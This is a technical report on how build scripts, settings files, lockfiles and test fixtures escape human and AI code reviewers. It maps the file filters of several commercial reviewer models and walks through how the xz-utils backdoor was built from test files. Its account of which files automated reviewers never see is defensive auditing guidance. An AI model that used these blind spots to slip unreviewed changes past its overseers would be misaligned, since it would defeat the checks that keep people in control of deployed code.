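# Configuration files, build scripts and test assets as hiding places outside a code reviewer's context

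## How files other than source code decide what a program does

Source code is the text that programmers write in a language such as C or Python. Other software turns it into a working program, using files that specify which source files to include, which options to switch on and which libraries to fetch. When the program runs, it reads more files for its settings. A change to any of these files can alter what the program does without any change to the source code.

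In code review, someone other than the author reads a change before it joins the project. The reader works mostly from a *diff*, the list of lines that the change adds to and removes from the *repository*, which holds the project's files and their history. The reader is now often a *reviewer model*, a language model that comments on the change or approves it. The model's *context* is everything it receives or opens while judging the change. *Context assembly* is the automated steps that select which parts of the change and the repository it receives. One of those steps may apply a *filter rule*, which removes files from the diff by name, extension, folder or a marker inside the file.

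The files around the source code can be extensive. According to *Build Code is Still Code* (Pappas and Gazzillo, 2026), the Linux kernel's build system has more than 200,000 lines, and an attacker can compromise a C program without changing any C code.

### The basic terms

The examples below all come from `postage`, an invented C program that runs as a web service and returns the cost of sending a parcel of a given weight.

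| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Build script | Code that configures, compiles and packages a program | `Makefile`, with the rule `postage: price.o rates.o` |
| Macro | A name that gets a value at build time and can include or exclude parts of the source code | `TEST`, which the compiler option `-DTEST` defines |
| Feature flag | A named setting that turns a code path on or off without a change to the code | `new_rates = off` in `settings.ini` |
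| Environment variable | A named value that the operating system or a CI service passes to a running program | `POSTAGE_SETTINGS=/etc/postage/settings.ini` |
| CI definition | A file that tells a continuous-integration (CI) service, which builds and tests a project automatically, what commands to run when code changes | `run: make check` in `.github/workflows/build.yml` |
| Test fixture | A data file in the repository for tests to read, often in binary form | `tests/parcel.bin`, a recorded request |
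| Generated file | A file that a tool writes from other files | `configure`, which the tool autoconf writes from `configure.ac` |
| Release archive | The packaged source that a project publishes, which can differ from its repository | `postage-1.4.tar.gz` |

"Macro" has a second meaning in Autoconf, a tool that prepares C projects for different kinds of machine. Autoconf macros expand into shell commands, and this report treats files of them as build scripts.

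Generated files also include the *lockfile*. Most programs rely on packages that other people wrote, which a tool called a package manager downloads. *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers* (Gamage, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) defines the lockfile as the package manager's record of the exact version of every package it chose, including packages that other packages need. Developers are not meant to edit it.

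### From repository to running service

`postage` goes through five steps on its way to a customer, and each step reads different files.

**Configure.** In 1991 David J. MacKenzie got tired of adjusting his package's `Makefile` for 20 platforms and wrote a small shell script, `configure`, to do it, according to GNU, the free-software project behind these tools. Today a developer writes `configure.ac`, and autoconf generates `configure` from it and from macro files such as `aclocal.m4`. On the machine that builds the program, `configure` inspects the system and fills in two templates, turning `Makefile.in` into `Makefile` and `config.h.in` into `config.h`, a file of macro definitions for the C code. Many projects also use Automake, which generates `Makefile.in` from a shorter file, `Makefile.am`. In those projects, the `Makefile` that controls the next step is generated in two stages from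 the file a developer wrote.

During compilation, `make` reads `Makefile`, checks the modification times of the files it mentions, and runs the commands for whatever is missing or out of date. Makefiles can also determine which source files are compiled. *Automated Detection of Configuration-Specific Security Vulnerabilities via Patch Analysis* (2026) traces how this works in FFmpeg, a video and audio toolkit. An option given to `configure` sets a value such as `CONFIG_FOO=yes`, and lines in the Makefiles add a file to the build only if that value is set. According to *A Comparison of 10 Sampling Algorithms for Configurable Systems* (2016), 97% of the source files in the Linux kernel and 80% of those in BusyBox, a set of small Unix tools, are compiled only in certain configurations.

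*A model and framework for reliable build systems* (2012) identifies inputs to compilation that usually go untracked, including the versions of the build tools, the system's own header files, the time of day and anything that comes over the network. Some real builds download files or query a remote database partway through.

The command `make check` runs the compiled program against the test fixtures. According to Pappas and Gazzillo, developers typically expect the compile step to touch only source code and the test step to read only test files and the compiled program. But `make` does not enforce this separation, and the 2024 backdoor in the compression library xz-utils depended on a build that read test files.

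In projects that use Automake, the command `make dist` gathers files into the release archive. Automake finds most of them using built-in rules, and O'Reilly's *What Goes In* lists the generated `configure` script among the files that Automake always includes. The developer lists any others in the `EXTRA_DIST` variable. GNU's *Basics of Distribution* advises against listing a folder there because everything in the folder is then included, even temporary editor files. The `TAR` environment variable can replace the program that packs the archive.

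When someone deploys `postage` to a server and starts it, the program looks up `POSTAGE_SETTINGS` to find its settings file, then reads the flags in that file. Larger services often query a separate flag store while they run. According to arc42's *Feature toggles*, teams that work this way manage the state of each flag outside the codebase and can enable a feature without redeploying.

The CI definition can control all five steps because it lists the commands. Changing one line of it can add a compiler option or skip the tests.

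### A three-line function

In this change to the function that sets the price, the line with a plus sign replaces the line with a minus sign.

```diff
 int price(int grams) {
-    return old_price(grams);
+    return enabled("new_rates") ? new_price(grams) : old_price(grams);
 }
```

The new line looks up the flag `new_rates` in `settings.ini`. The function returns the new price if the flag is on and the old price if it is off. This pattern is ordinary, and Hodgson (2017) builds a very similar function in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, with default flag values that may come from a configuration file.

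Suppose two copies of the repository differ only in one line of `settings.ini`, which reads `new_rates = off` in one and `new_rates = on` in the other. The change above produces the same diff in both. Merging it changes nothing for customers if the flag is off, but every customer pays the new rate if it is on. A reviewer who has only the diff, however skilled, cannot tell which copy it came from, so any definite answer about whether the merge affects customers will be wrong for one copy. Seeing the line from `settings.ini` would help a great deal, but it only establishes the value in the repository, and `POSTAGE_SETTINGS` on the server may point to a different file.

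A reviewer may also see a setting without the code it controls. When somebody changes `off` to `on` six months later, the diff is a single line in a settings file and doesn't include the function that gives the line its meaning. *Code Review of Build System Specifications* (Nejati, Alfadel and McIntosh, 2023) gives the example of Knight Capital Group, a trading firm that lost $440 million in less than an hour after an incorrect configuration setting reactivated outdated code.

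Macros make the same kind of choice earlier, when the program is compiled. GCC's *Conditionals*, part of the documentation for GNU's C compiler, explains that a program tests an `if` statement while it runs, whereas a preprocessor conditional (a line such as `#ifdef TEST`) takes effect during compilation. An example in Linuxtopia's *Defining macros* prints "Running..." when compiled plainly, and prints "Test mode" before it when `TEST` is defined. The plain version of the finished program doesn't contain the extra line, so watching it run would not reveal that line. One source file can therefore produce two different programs, and the option that decides which one may be in the `Makefile`, as eCosCentric's *The C Preprocessor* notes.

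### Four ways a file escapes review

A change can edit a file that a filter rule hides from the reviewer. GitHub has a mild form of this. A project can mark files as generated in a file named `.gitattributes`, and GitHub then hides them in the diff by default. The mark can be wrong for a particular file. One `.gitattributes` file hosted by the Chromium browser project turns the mark off for two folders of generated code, with a comment that people must review the generated comments and examples there because they may be incorrect. Automated review products also have filter rules.

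A file can be **unchanged and not retrieved**, as `settings.ini` was in the example. Because it is not in the diff, the reviewer sees it only if context assembly fetches it or the reviewer looks for it. Build scripts present the same problem on a larger scale. Changes to them often have effects well beyond the files in the diff, and reviewers have difficulty following those effects without dedicated tools, according to *Does Impact Analysis Support the Review of Changes to Build Specifications?*, a study proposal from the University of Waterloo.

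Reviewers can't read some of the files they are shown. For a binary fixture such as `tests/parcel.bin`, an ordinary diff reports only that the file differs. Some text is also unreadable in practice. Most lockfiles contain checksums, long strings of characters that a package manager compares with the package it downloads. None of the 15 developers whom Gamage and colleagues interviewed pays attention to these in review. They reasonably rely on the package manager to do the comparison, but this means that a person has looked at the line without checking it.

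Some of the inputs that determine what a program does are not in the repository, so a reviewer could read all of it without finding them. They include flag values in a separate store, environment variables on the server, headers on the build machine and files that a build downloads. They also include a generated `configure` script if the project publishes it in the release archive but never commits it.

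A file can fall under more than one of these headings, so it matters which obstacle a fix addresses. For example, if a filter rule removes a binary fixture, lifting the rule would still leave the fixture unreadable.

### What makes a hiding place

A file is a hiding place if it affects what the program does and no reviewer reads it. Both conditions are necessary, since an unread list of contributors is harmless as long as nothing uses it, and a settings file that two people check line by line is a poor place to hide anything. An honest mistake in an unread file that affects the program can go unnoticed for as long as deliberate sabotage.

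"No reviewer" includes people, so the second condition fails if a colleague who knows the build reads every change to the `Makefile`, even if a reviewer model never receives the file. Eight of the nine developers whom Nejati and colleagues interviewed said that significant build changes always go to such a specialist. Minor changes may not, and a change can look minor because it takes effect in another file.

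The first condition is harder to check than it looks, because a file's name and folder are weak evidence of what reads it. Test data should affect only tests, but the build scripts determine whether it does.

### Why reviewers skip these files

People who leave lockfiles out of review mostly have good reasons. A lockfile can run to thousands of lines after a routine update, and all five of the JavaScript developers interviewed by Gamage and colleagues found theirs too long and hard to read. A Python developer said he got little value from reviewing the diff. When the reviewer is a model, the operator usually pays by the amount of text. The model can also take in only so much at once, so ten thousand lines of package versions may leave no room for the function that needed reading.

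Most build changes are also routine. Ghammam and Almukhtar (2026), in *AI builds, We Analyze*, used a tool that looks for known bad practices to examine 945 build files that AI coding agents had changed across 387 proposed changes. In 824 files the tool found no problems before or after the change, and a closer look at 100 of those found mostly version updates and small structural edits. In 66 files (7%), the agents introduced new problems, including passwords or keys written directly into the file. Developers merged 61.4% of the proposals, in most cases as soon as the automated checks passed and without editing anything. They may still have read the changes, but this pattern suggests that they relied heavily on a passing build, which mainly shows that the program can be built.

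Nejati and colleagues made the largest count of how people treat these files, analysing 502,931 sets of changes from Qt and Eclipse, two big open-source communities. Reviews drew a comment 5.87% of the time when a change touched only build files, compared with 16.61% for production code alone and 12.52% for test code alone. When Nejati described an early version of the finding on Qt's mailing list in 2022, developers objected. Welbourne (2022), in *Code Review of Build File Changes*, replied that the comparison needs to control for how complex the changes are. His objection is reasonable, because a one-line version update gives a reviewer little to discuss, and separating build-only changes from mixed ones does not control for complexity.

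Simplicity may not fully explain the low comment rate. In the interviews, seven of the nine developers called build files inherently complex, and eight named a lack of attention to build systems as an obstacle to reviewing them. A larger share of comments on build files also concerned defects than earlier studies had found for production and test code. The low comment rate therefore probably reflects both trivial changes that needed no discussion and difficult ones that few people felt able to discuss, but the study cannot show how much each contributed.

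## Finding out which files a reviewer model never receives

The developers in those studies had the build files in front of them but often passed over them. A reviewer model may never receive such files, because context assembly can remove them before the model starts reading, and the finished review may not show that they were removed. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, Copilot code review makes no comment in 29% of its reviews. A developer who gets no comment on a `Makefile` can't tell whether the model read it and found nothing wrong or never received it.

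### How context assembly works

Most automated reviewers follow some version of six steps, though the order varies and some products skip a step. Three files from `postage` show what each step does: `settings.ini`, `Makefile` and the binary fixture `tests/parcel.bin`.

**Reading the diff.** If the change edits `settings.ini` or `Makefile`, the diff shows the edited lines as text, but for the fixture it shows only that the file differs. According to GitHub's *Application card*, Copilot code review adds the title and description of the *pull request* (GitHub's name for a proposed change) and any instructions the project has written for Copilot. So the model may receive the author's description of a new fixture, such as "update test data", without any of the data.

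The published filter rules described below mostly keep `Makefile` and `.ini` files, but some drop the equivalent files in JavaScript and Java projects. Filtering often removes binary fixtures too.

**Choosing a review depth.** Some systems review changes less thoroughly when they look small. An edit to `settings.ini` or `Makefile` is often a line or two, and a binary file normally adds nothing to the line count. The count also depends on whether the system filters files first. If a change adds 8 lines to a `Makefile` and 1,850 to a lockfile, the total is 1,858 lines, enough for a thorough review in almost any system, but it drops to 8 if the lockfile is filtered out before counting. Copilot code review avoids this problem because an administrator sets the depth, Low or Medium, for a whole repository (GitHub, 2026).

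**Retrieving related code.** The system now looks for unchanged files that might help, and the method determines what it can find:

- Following imports means opening the files that the changed code names, as in `#include "price.h"`. This finds headers. It does not find `settings.ini`, which the program opens only when it runs, or the `Makefile`, which no C file includes.
- Symbol references connect a function's definition to the places that call it. The flag name `new_rates` is only a string in quotation marks, so a symbol index has no link from the code to the line in `settings.ini`.
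- A text search for `new_rates` does find that line. Searching for `parcel.bin` finds the rule in the `Makefile` that uses the fixture, but not what the fixture contains.
- Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a piece of text, so that a search can return passages similar to the changed code. A bare line like `new_rates = off` gives such a search little to work with.

An index can also have its own filters. A March 2026 change to a code-search tool documented six layers of file filtering, added common lockfiles to the tool's skip list, and added TOML, a widely used configuration format, to its supported languages (aeneasr, 2026, *docs*).

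**Cutting to the token budget.** Models read text as *tokens*, pieces about the length of a short word, and can hold a limited number at once. CodeRabbit, which sells an automated reviewer, makes a final pass to cut what it considers noise from the collected material, according to its *The art and science of context engineering for AI code reviews* (2025). A settings file uses few tokens but can easily be ranked low. A long generated `Makefile` is an obvious candidate for a summary, and an earlier step has usually removed the test fixture.

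Fixed limits can also keep material from a reviewer model, though more crudely. Until June 2026, Copilot code review read only the first 4,000 characters of a project's instruction files, according to GitHub (2026), so a request to check the build scripts had no effect if it came after that point. Until August, it also could not review changes of more than 300 files or 20,000 lines (GitHub, 2026).

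**Opening further files.** Some reviewer models have tools for listing folders, opening files and searching. Copilot code review has worked this way since March (GitHub, *Copilot code review now runs on an agentic architecture*, 2026). Tools make up for much of what retrieval misses. A model that reads `enabled("new_rates")` in the diff can search for the name and open `settings.ini`, and it can open the `Makefile` to see how the program is built. It can also open the fixture, but it probably can't interpret the bytes. GitHub has also added, in public preview, connections to outside systems, which could in principle include a team's flag store.

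But the model relies mainly on the diff to learn what has changed, so if a filter has removed a file from the diff, nothing prompts the model to open it. The section "Adding the missing files to the review and measuring what it catches" covers how much the extra context improves reviews.

### Removal from the diff and removal from reach

A filter can remove a file from the diff while leaving it on the disk where the model's tools run. The model can still open the file, but it sees only the current contents, with no sign that they are new. If it reads `new_rates = on` in `settings.ini`, it can't tell whether the flag was just turned on or has been on for years. To find out, it would have to compare versions itself, with a command such as `git diff`, if its tools allow that.

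Removing a file from the model's reach hides it more completely, because the model cannot open the file even if it searches for it. CodeRabbit also applies a project's path filters to Git's sparse checkout, a feature that copies only part of a repository to disk. Someone who filters out a folder to stop tiresome comments about it may therefore accidentally remove it from the reviewer's searches too. Path filters and sparse checkout match paths differently, and CodeRabbit warns that its tools may have access to a different set of files from the set under review.

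### Cloudflare's filters and review tiers

Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (April 2026) is the most detailed public account of such a system. The company, which runs a large internet network, built the reviewer for its own engineers. Up to seven specialised models review each change, covering areas such as security, performance and documentation. A coordinating model merges their findings, posts one comment, and approves or blocks the change.

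Before any model receives code, a filter drops lockfiles from nine package managers and tools, including `package-lock.json`, `Cargo.lock` and `go.sum`. It also drops copies of third-party packages, compressed or bundled JavaScript and CSS (`.min.js`, `.min.css`, `.bundle.js`), and source maps, which link compressed code back to the original. None of the published patterns would match `settings.ini`, `Makefile` or `tests/parcel.bin`.

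The filter then scans the first few lines of each file for signs that a tool wrote it, such as `// @generated` or `/* eslint-disable */`. The second comment turns off ESLint, a program that checks JavaScript for likely mistakes. It is a weak sign because, although code generators often add it, people also use it to silence warnings in handwritten files. If the rule works as Cloudflare describes, the filter removes those handwritten files from the diff too.

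Cloudflare exempts database migrations, scripts that change the structure of a database, from the marker rule. Migration tools often mark them as generated, but a migration can delete a column of customer data, and the company wants every such change reviewed. The same reasoning applies to any file that a tool generates and a person then edits.

After filtering, the rest of the change goes to one of three review tiers. A change that touches more than 50 files, or any path that sounds related to security, such as `auth/` or `crypto/`, gets the full review. Otherwise, a change in at most 20 files is "trivial" if it has up to 10 lines and "lite" if it has up to 100. All other changes get the full review. A trivial change gets one general reviewer and the coordinator, which runs on a cheaper model than usual. A lite review uses four agents, and the full review includes every specialist, including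 the security reviewer.

This rule works well for a typo in a README but less well for configuration, because the line that turns on `new_rates` for every customer counts as a trivial change. Moving the file to `auth/settings.ini` would trigger the full review, even though the file would still do the same thing.

Cloudflare's reviewers can partly compensate by searching. The system saves each file's changes separately, and each specialist reads the ones relevant to its subject. The specialists can also open source files and search the whole codebase, and the coordinator does not control which tools they use. They can therefore probably still open the lockfiles that the filter drops. Their time is limited, however. Most specialists have five minutes, and the code-quality reviewer, which reads more files, has ten.

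Between 10 March and 9 April 2026 the system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 proposed changes in 5,169 repositories. The median review took 3 minutes 39 seconds and cost $0.98. Cloudflare broke the costs down by tier:

| Tier | Reviews | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 24,529 | $0.20 |
| Lite | 27,558 | $0.67 |
| Full | 78,611 | $1.68 |

The reviewers produced 159,103 findings, about 1.2 per review, and engineers overrode the system on only 0.6% of changes. These figures show that people tolerate the tool and use it heavily, but they don't measure how many problems the filters caused it to miss, because engineers can't override a comment that the model never made. The system also leans towards approval, and a single warning in an otherwise clean change doesn't block it.

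At average prices, giving every trivial change the full review would have added about $36,000 to a monthly bill of roughly $156,000. The true increase would probably be lower, since small changes cost less to read. Adding build scripts and settings files to the list of sensitive paths would cost only part of that and would fix the `settings.ini` problem directly.

### What Copilot, Augment and CodeRabbit leave out

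GitHub's index of Copilot reference pages links to *Files excluded from GitHub Copilot code review*. As of August 2026, that page lists around 50 file names and 17 patterns as examples. Copilot code review "will not consider the file" if a pull request includes a file that matches one of them.

Lockfiles and logs make up a good part of the list, but it also includes `jest.config.js`, `next.config.js` and `tailwind.config.js`, which are called configuration files but are ordinary JavaScript programs. The test runner Jest executes `jest.config.js` before it runs any tests, and the website framework Next.js executes `next.config.js` when it builds the site. The list also includes the build scripts `build.gradle`, `build.gradle.kts` and `build.sbt`, written in Groovy, Kotlin and Scala respectively. One pattern drops everything in a folder named `bin`, apart from Rust files and one SAP product's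 folder. A `bin` folder holds compiled output in some projects and handwritten scripts in others.

It is less clear whether Copilot's tools can still open these files. "Will not consider" suggests they can't, but a model that searches the repository may still find an unchanged `jest.config.js`. A team that depends on the answer should test this on its own repository.

Augment Code, another company with an automated reviewer, lists file types that "are not typically code files" in its *Review Guidelines*. The list includes many archive (`.xz`, `.gz`, `.zip`), data (`.csv`, `.dat`) and image formats, but not `jest.config.js` or `build.gradle`. A few of the listed types are closer to code than that description suggests. Python can run code contained in a `.pkl` file while loading it, and a `.jar` file usually contains compiled Java. The extension `.work`, listed under "Log and output files",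 also matches `go.work`, a hand-written file that specifies which local copies of packages Go's build tool should use.

The default paths in CodeRabbit's *Path-based review instructions* are mostly the same as Augment's, but also include `.bin`. The table compares the published rules for some typical files.

| File | Cloudflare | Copilot | Augment Code | CodeRabbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `package-lock.json` | dropped | dropped | dropped | dropped |
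| `jest.config.js` | not listed | dropped | not listed | not listed |
| `build.gradle` | not listed | dropped | not listed | not listed |
| `Makefile` | not listed | not listed | not listed | not listed |
| `settings.ini` | not listed | not listed | not listed | not listed |
| `rates.csv` | not listed | not listed | dropped | dropped |
| `tests/sample.xz` | not listed | not listed | dropped | dropped |
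| `tests/parcel.bin` | not listed | not listed | not listed | dropped |
| `generated/api.c` | dropped if marked | dropped | dropped | dropped |

A file missing from a product's exclusion list may still go unread, particularly if it is binary or the product is Copilot, whose list is incomplete by its own account. Even so, the gaps clearly differ: Copilot excludes a Java project's build script, while Augment and CodeRabbit exclude the fixtures of a project that tests a compression library. Running two products would close some of these gaps, but all four exclude lockfiles.

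### Exclusions that a team adds itself

Administrators of a repository, an organisation or an enterprise can add to the list of files that Copilot must ignore, and Copilot code review has respected these settings since June, according to GitHub. The settings prevent the reviewer from using those files during a review. Companies usually have a good reason to exclude files, such as keeping passwords or trade secrets from a model. But when GitHub (2025) previewed the feature on its website, its examples were `secrets.json`, every file ending in `.cfg`, and everything in `/scripts/`. A company that copied them would hide a good deal of its configuration and some of its build code from the reviewer.

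These rules are in GitHub's settings pages, so a developer who reads the whole repository won't find them. GitHub's *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026) announced that the desktop app and the command-line version now apply the same exclusions, so asking another Copilot tool for a second opinion may not help either. The settings are also limited as a way of keeping secrets, because according to GitHub they don't cover symbolic links (entries that point to another file), and a code editor may pass some build settings to Copilot indirectly.

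Augment Code and CodeRabbit keep the project's own rules in a file in the repository. Anyone can read that file, and any contributor can propose an edit to it. An example custom rule from Augment Code skips everything in `build/`, which holds compiled output in some projects and build scripts in others. A sample in CodeRabbit's documentation skips `.github/`, where GitHub projects keep their CI definitions.

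Adding a pattern to CodeRabbit's rules to widen a review can also narrow it. A pattern includes files unless it starts with an exclamation mark, which makes it exclude them. CodeRabbit gives the example of a team that excludes all `.json` files and then adds `package.json` as an exception. The included pattern limits the review to files of that name, and the exclusion removes those too, so the reviewer receives no files. By the same logic, a team that adds `src/**` to ensure its source code is reviewed may exclude the `Makefile` in the top folder.

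A change to any of these rule files alters what every later review can find, so a person should approve it.

### Checking files that claim to be generated

A marker such as `@generated` is a claim by whoever last saved the file. It is usually true, but it becomes false when someone fixes a bug by editing the generated file directly, or starts a new file by copying an old one, header included. The filter rule relies on the marker without checking whether it is accurate.

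Regenerating the file gives the missing comparison, and a CI job can do it for every change:

1. Start from a clean copy of the repository, with the exact version of the generator that the project uses.
2. Delete the generated files. Otherwise a generator that has stopped writing one of them leaves the old copy in place, and the check passes.
3. Run the generator.
4. Run `git diff --exit-code`, which reports failure if any file that Git tracks differs from the committed version.

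If the files match, a reviewer can skip them and read the inputs. A mismatch usually has a harmless cause, such as a different version of the generator or a date in the output. Teams that leave these false alarms in place soon start ignoring the check, so it is worth pinning the generator version and removing the date. The remaining mismatches are hand edits and outdated files, and somebody should look at both.

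The comparison shows only that the output follows from the input and the generator. If a filter also hides the input, the check only matches one unread file against another. If the same change edits the generator, a reviewer has to read that edit too.

Some files don't suit this check. A migration tool typically writes each script by comparing two states of the database, and it can't produce the script again after the migration has run. This is another reason to read migrations, as Cloudflare does. Regenerating a lockfile may pick newer packages. For JavaScript projects, the command `npm ci` is a better test because it stops if `package-lock.json` and the hand-written `package.json` disagree, but it doesn't check whether the chosen versions are safe.

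The command `git grep -l "@generated"` lists every file that contains that marker. Reviewers should treat any of these files as handwritten if nobody can name the command that produces it.

### An audit of what the reviewer receives

Published rules only say what ought to happen. The following audit compares them with what does happen in a particular repository.

1. **List the files that affect behaviour.** `git ls-files` prints every file that Git tracks. For each one, find out whether the build, the tests, the CI service or the running program reads it. Searching the repository for the file's name is a quick start. A firmer test is to delete the file in a scratch copy, then build, test and run the program. A failure shows that something reads the file. If everything works, the question stays open, because a program may fall back on default settings or read the file only in some configurations.
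2. **Collect the rules, with dates.** Include the vendor's default list, the project's review settings, the ignore file of any search index, and exclusions that administrators have set. Developers may have to ask for the last of these.
3. **Match the rules against the files.** This gives a list of expected gaps.
4. **Compare the list with a real review.** A team that runs its own system can save the full prompt and log every file the model opens. CodeRabbit lists the files that its default rules skipped in a summary with each review, and CodeRabbit has a setting, off by default, that also reports the extra context it used. With other products, a team can use the test words described below.
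5. **Choose a remedy for each gap that matters.** The team can lift the rule for that path, check the file automatically, or require approval from a named person. On GitHub, a file called `CODEOWNERS` can assign that person.
6. **Repeat the audit when the product changes.** Copilot code review gained search tools in March 2026, began to respect administrators' exclusions in June and lost its size limit in August, so an audit from February would now be wrong in several places.

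A tester can check which files a reviewer model receives by putting a different made-up word in each kind of file on a test branch, in a comment or an unused value. All the words start with the same unusual prefix, and the reviewer's custom instructions ask it to repeat any word that starts that way. The instructions contain only the prefix, so the model can't copy a word from them. If the model repeats a word, it received that file. A missing word is weaker evidence, since the model may have ignored the request, but it becomes more convincing if the test is repeated a few times. A word in a normal source file shows whether the method works at all. To test whether the reviewer can find files that the change doesn't touch, the tester first commits a word to such a file on the main branch, then asks the reviewer to search for it.

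### A change of 12 files

Suppose `postage` now has a small web page for staff, and a developer proposes a change that adds a new parcel size. The project's invented reviewer combines the kinds of rule described above. It drops lockfiles, `jest.config.js`, anything ending in `.csv`, `.bin` or `.svg`, and anything marked `@generated`. If a file has more than 300 changed lines, the model gets a one-line summary. An administrator has also excluded all `.ini` files because some contain passwords.

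| File | Changed lines | What the model received | In reach? | What the file affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `price.c` | 22 | shown | yes | the service |
| `price.h` | 2 | shown | yes | the service |
| `Makefile` | 3 | shown | yes | the service |
| `web/form.js` | 410 | summarised | yes | the service |
| `tests/test_price.c` | 640 | summarised | yes | test results |
| `settings.ini` | 2 | dropped | no | the service |
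| `rates.csv` | 60 | dropped | yes | the service |
| `rates.c` | 60 | dropped | yes | the service |
| `web/package-lock.json` | 1,850 | dropped | yes | the service |
| `web/jest.config.js` | 4 | dropped | yes | test results |
| `tests/parcel.bin` | binary | dropped | yes, but unreadable | test results |
| `docs/logo.svg` | 30 | dropped | yes | nothing |

The model received three files in full. Of the seven that it didn't receive, four affect the running service and two affect the tests.

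`rates.csv` and `rates.c` are the most worrying pair. A script turns the prices in `rates.csv` into `rates.c`, which the compiler builds into the program. One rule drops the table as data and another drops the C file as generated, so a misplaced decimal point could reach customers without the reviewer seeing it. Regenerating `rates.c` wouldn't catch it, because both files would contain the same wrong price. The simplest remedy is to lift the `.csv` rule for this one file and keep the regeneration check for `rates.c`.

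The administrator's rule hides `settings.ini` to protect passwords, so the team should move the passwords elsewhere and narrow the rule. Until then, a person has to read every change to the file. `jest.config.js` can determine which of the web page's tests run, so a reviewer who relies on a passing test run is also relying on that file. Giving the model all three files would add 66 lines to the review.

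The lockfile can stay out of the diff if the CI service runs `npm ci` and a person approves any new package. The developer could split the change to `web/form.js` into smaller ones, each below the limit for summaries, and doesn't need to do anything about the logo.

The remaining file is `tests/parcel.bin`. The table is based on the assumption that only the test step reads it, which a reviewer can check in the `Makefile`. Lifting the `.bin` rule would not help, because the model can't read the file.

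## Checking test files: the xz-utils payload

The audit of `postage` relied on an unchecked assumption that only the tests read `tests/parcel.bin`. In 2024 the same assumption turned out to be false for two test files in xz-utils, a set of compression tools for Linux and similar systems. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) reports that package installers and the Linux kernel use xz compression.

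The two fixtures contained most of a *backdoor*, hidden code that lets an outsider in. When some Linux distributions built xz into a package, the build extracted code from the fixtures and added it to `liblzma`, the library that other programs load to read compressed data. One of those programs was `sshd`, the server that accepts remote logins. Anyone with the attacker's key could then run commands on the machine without logging in.

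### From the first commit to the release

Over more than two years, someone using the name Jia Tan sent useful patches to xz while other accounts, probably fake, pressed its maintainer, Lasse Collin, to share control. Jia Tan could commit directly by the end of 2022 and first built a release in March 2023, according to Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

On 15 February 2024, Jia Tan added `build-to-host.m4` to `.gitignore`, the list of files Git should ignore, according to *Re: GNU Coding Standards, automake, and the recent xz-utils backdoor* (Bachmeyer, 2024), which reconstructs the sequence of events from the Git history. Lins and colleagues call the new line an essential preparation because it kept the macro file out of the repository. Collin's commit-by-commit review, published by Tukaani, the project behind xz, calls the line correct. The command that prepares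 a release copies in this file along with several other macro files, and ignoring such copies is normal. Collin's view is more useful to a reviewer because it means even a careful reading of that diff would have found nothing wrong.

The file's presence also had an innocent explanation, since xz uses GNU gettext to handle translated messages, and gettext had started using the macro a year earlier.

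On 23 February Jia Tan committed five test files, including `bad-3-corrupt_lzma2.xz` and `good-large_compressed.lzma`. Version 5.6.0 came out the next day. Compared with GNU's standard copy, the `build-to-host.m4` in its release archive had extra lines, a higher version number and a newer copyright year. In *xz backdoor*, posted under his account name, Larhzu (2024), Collin confirmed that Jia Tan created and signed the archives for both 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. Jia Tan also disabled a check for Landlock, a Linux sandbox (see the next section).

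Debian put 5.6.0 into its unstable branch on 26 February and its testing branch on 5 March. Version 5.6.1, with altered copies of the two fixtures, followed on 9 March.

### Which build step read which file

Cox's *The xz attack shell script* (2024) follows the build line by line. Leaving out the code, the order was:

1. **`configure` read the first fixture.** Autoconf had expanded the altered macro file into this script. It searched the whole source folder for a file containing a certain pattern of characters, and only `bad-3-corrupt_lzma2.xz` matched. It then reversed a simple swap of byte values, decompressed the result and ran it as a shell script.
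2. **That script read the second fixture.** It unpacked `good-large_compressed.lzma` and recovered a longer script from part of it. The longer script checked what kind of build was under way. If the answer suited it, it added lines to `src/liblzma/Makefile`, which `configure` had just generated.
3. **`make` read both again.** It first compiled the library from the ordinary source code. The added lines then ran the hidden scripts a second time, and this time they extracted an *object file*, a piece of compiled machine code, from `good-large_compressed.lzma`. They recompiled two of xz's C files with small changes and linked the object file into `liblzma`.

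All of this happened before any test ran. The changed C code went straight to the compiler, so the C files in the source folder still matched the repository. The added `Makefile` lines were easier to find, although the script had scattered them through a long generated file. One of them defined a variable whose name ended in `dir` but whose value was a file path.

The payload went in only if several conditions held:

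- The build was for Linux on an x86-64 processor.
- It used the GNU compiler and the GNU linker.
- It produced a shared library and supported *indirect functions*, which let a library choose between versions of a function when a program loads it.
- Both fixtures were present, and the C files looked as the script expected.
- The build was part of making a Debian or RPM package. The script looked for a file named `debian/rules` or for the environment variable `RPM_ARCH` with the value `x86_64`.

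A developer who unpacked the archive and ran `./configure` and `make` by hand therefore normally got a clean library. So did anyone who built from Git, which never contained the altered macro file. A check of either build would have correctly found no backdoor, even though the package that users installed contained one.

### How Andres Freund found it

`sshd` doesn't use `liblzma` directly. Debian and several other distributions modify `sshd` to notify systemd, the program that starts services, when it is ready. The modification loads a systemd library, which at the time loaded `liblzma`.

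Andres Freund, a software developer, noticed over several weeks that remote logins on Debian's unstable branch were using a lot of processor time. He also saw errors from valgrind, a tool that finds memory mistakes in running programs. His public report of 29 March appears in full in Delalande's *Re: backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), a reply on the same mailing list. Trying to log in as a nonexistent user took 0.299 seconds with the old library and 0.807 with the new one.

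Freund first suspected Debian's package. He recorded which instructions the processor ran with the backdoor active and inactive, and looked for where the two recordings diverged. The delay came from the payload searching through tables of function names in memory so that it could replace the function that checks login keys.

At first the delay disappeared when he started `sshd` by hand, because the payload checked its environment before acting. He reproduced the delay by starting `sshd` with almost no environment variables, much as systemd would. Anyone measuring a suspicious service should run it the way the system does, or at least with the same environment.

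The valgrind errors had offered an earlier chance. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, Red Hat's distributions began to show them on 4 March, in a function called `_get_cpuid`. The function came from the hidden object file, and xz's own source code doesn't define it. Jia Tan committed a supposed fix to the source code on 8 March, but the real fix was the pair of altered fixtures committed the next day. (Bachmeyer dates those to 8 March too, probably because of time zones.)

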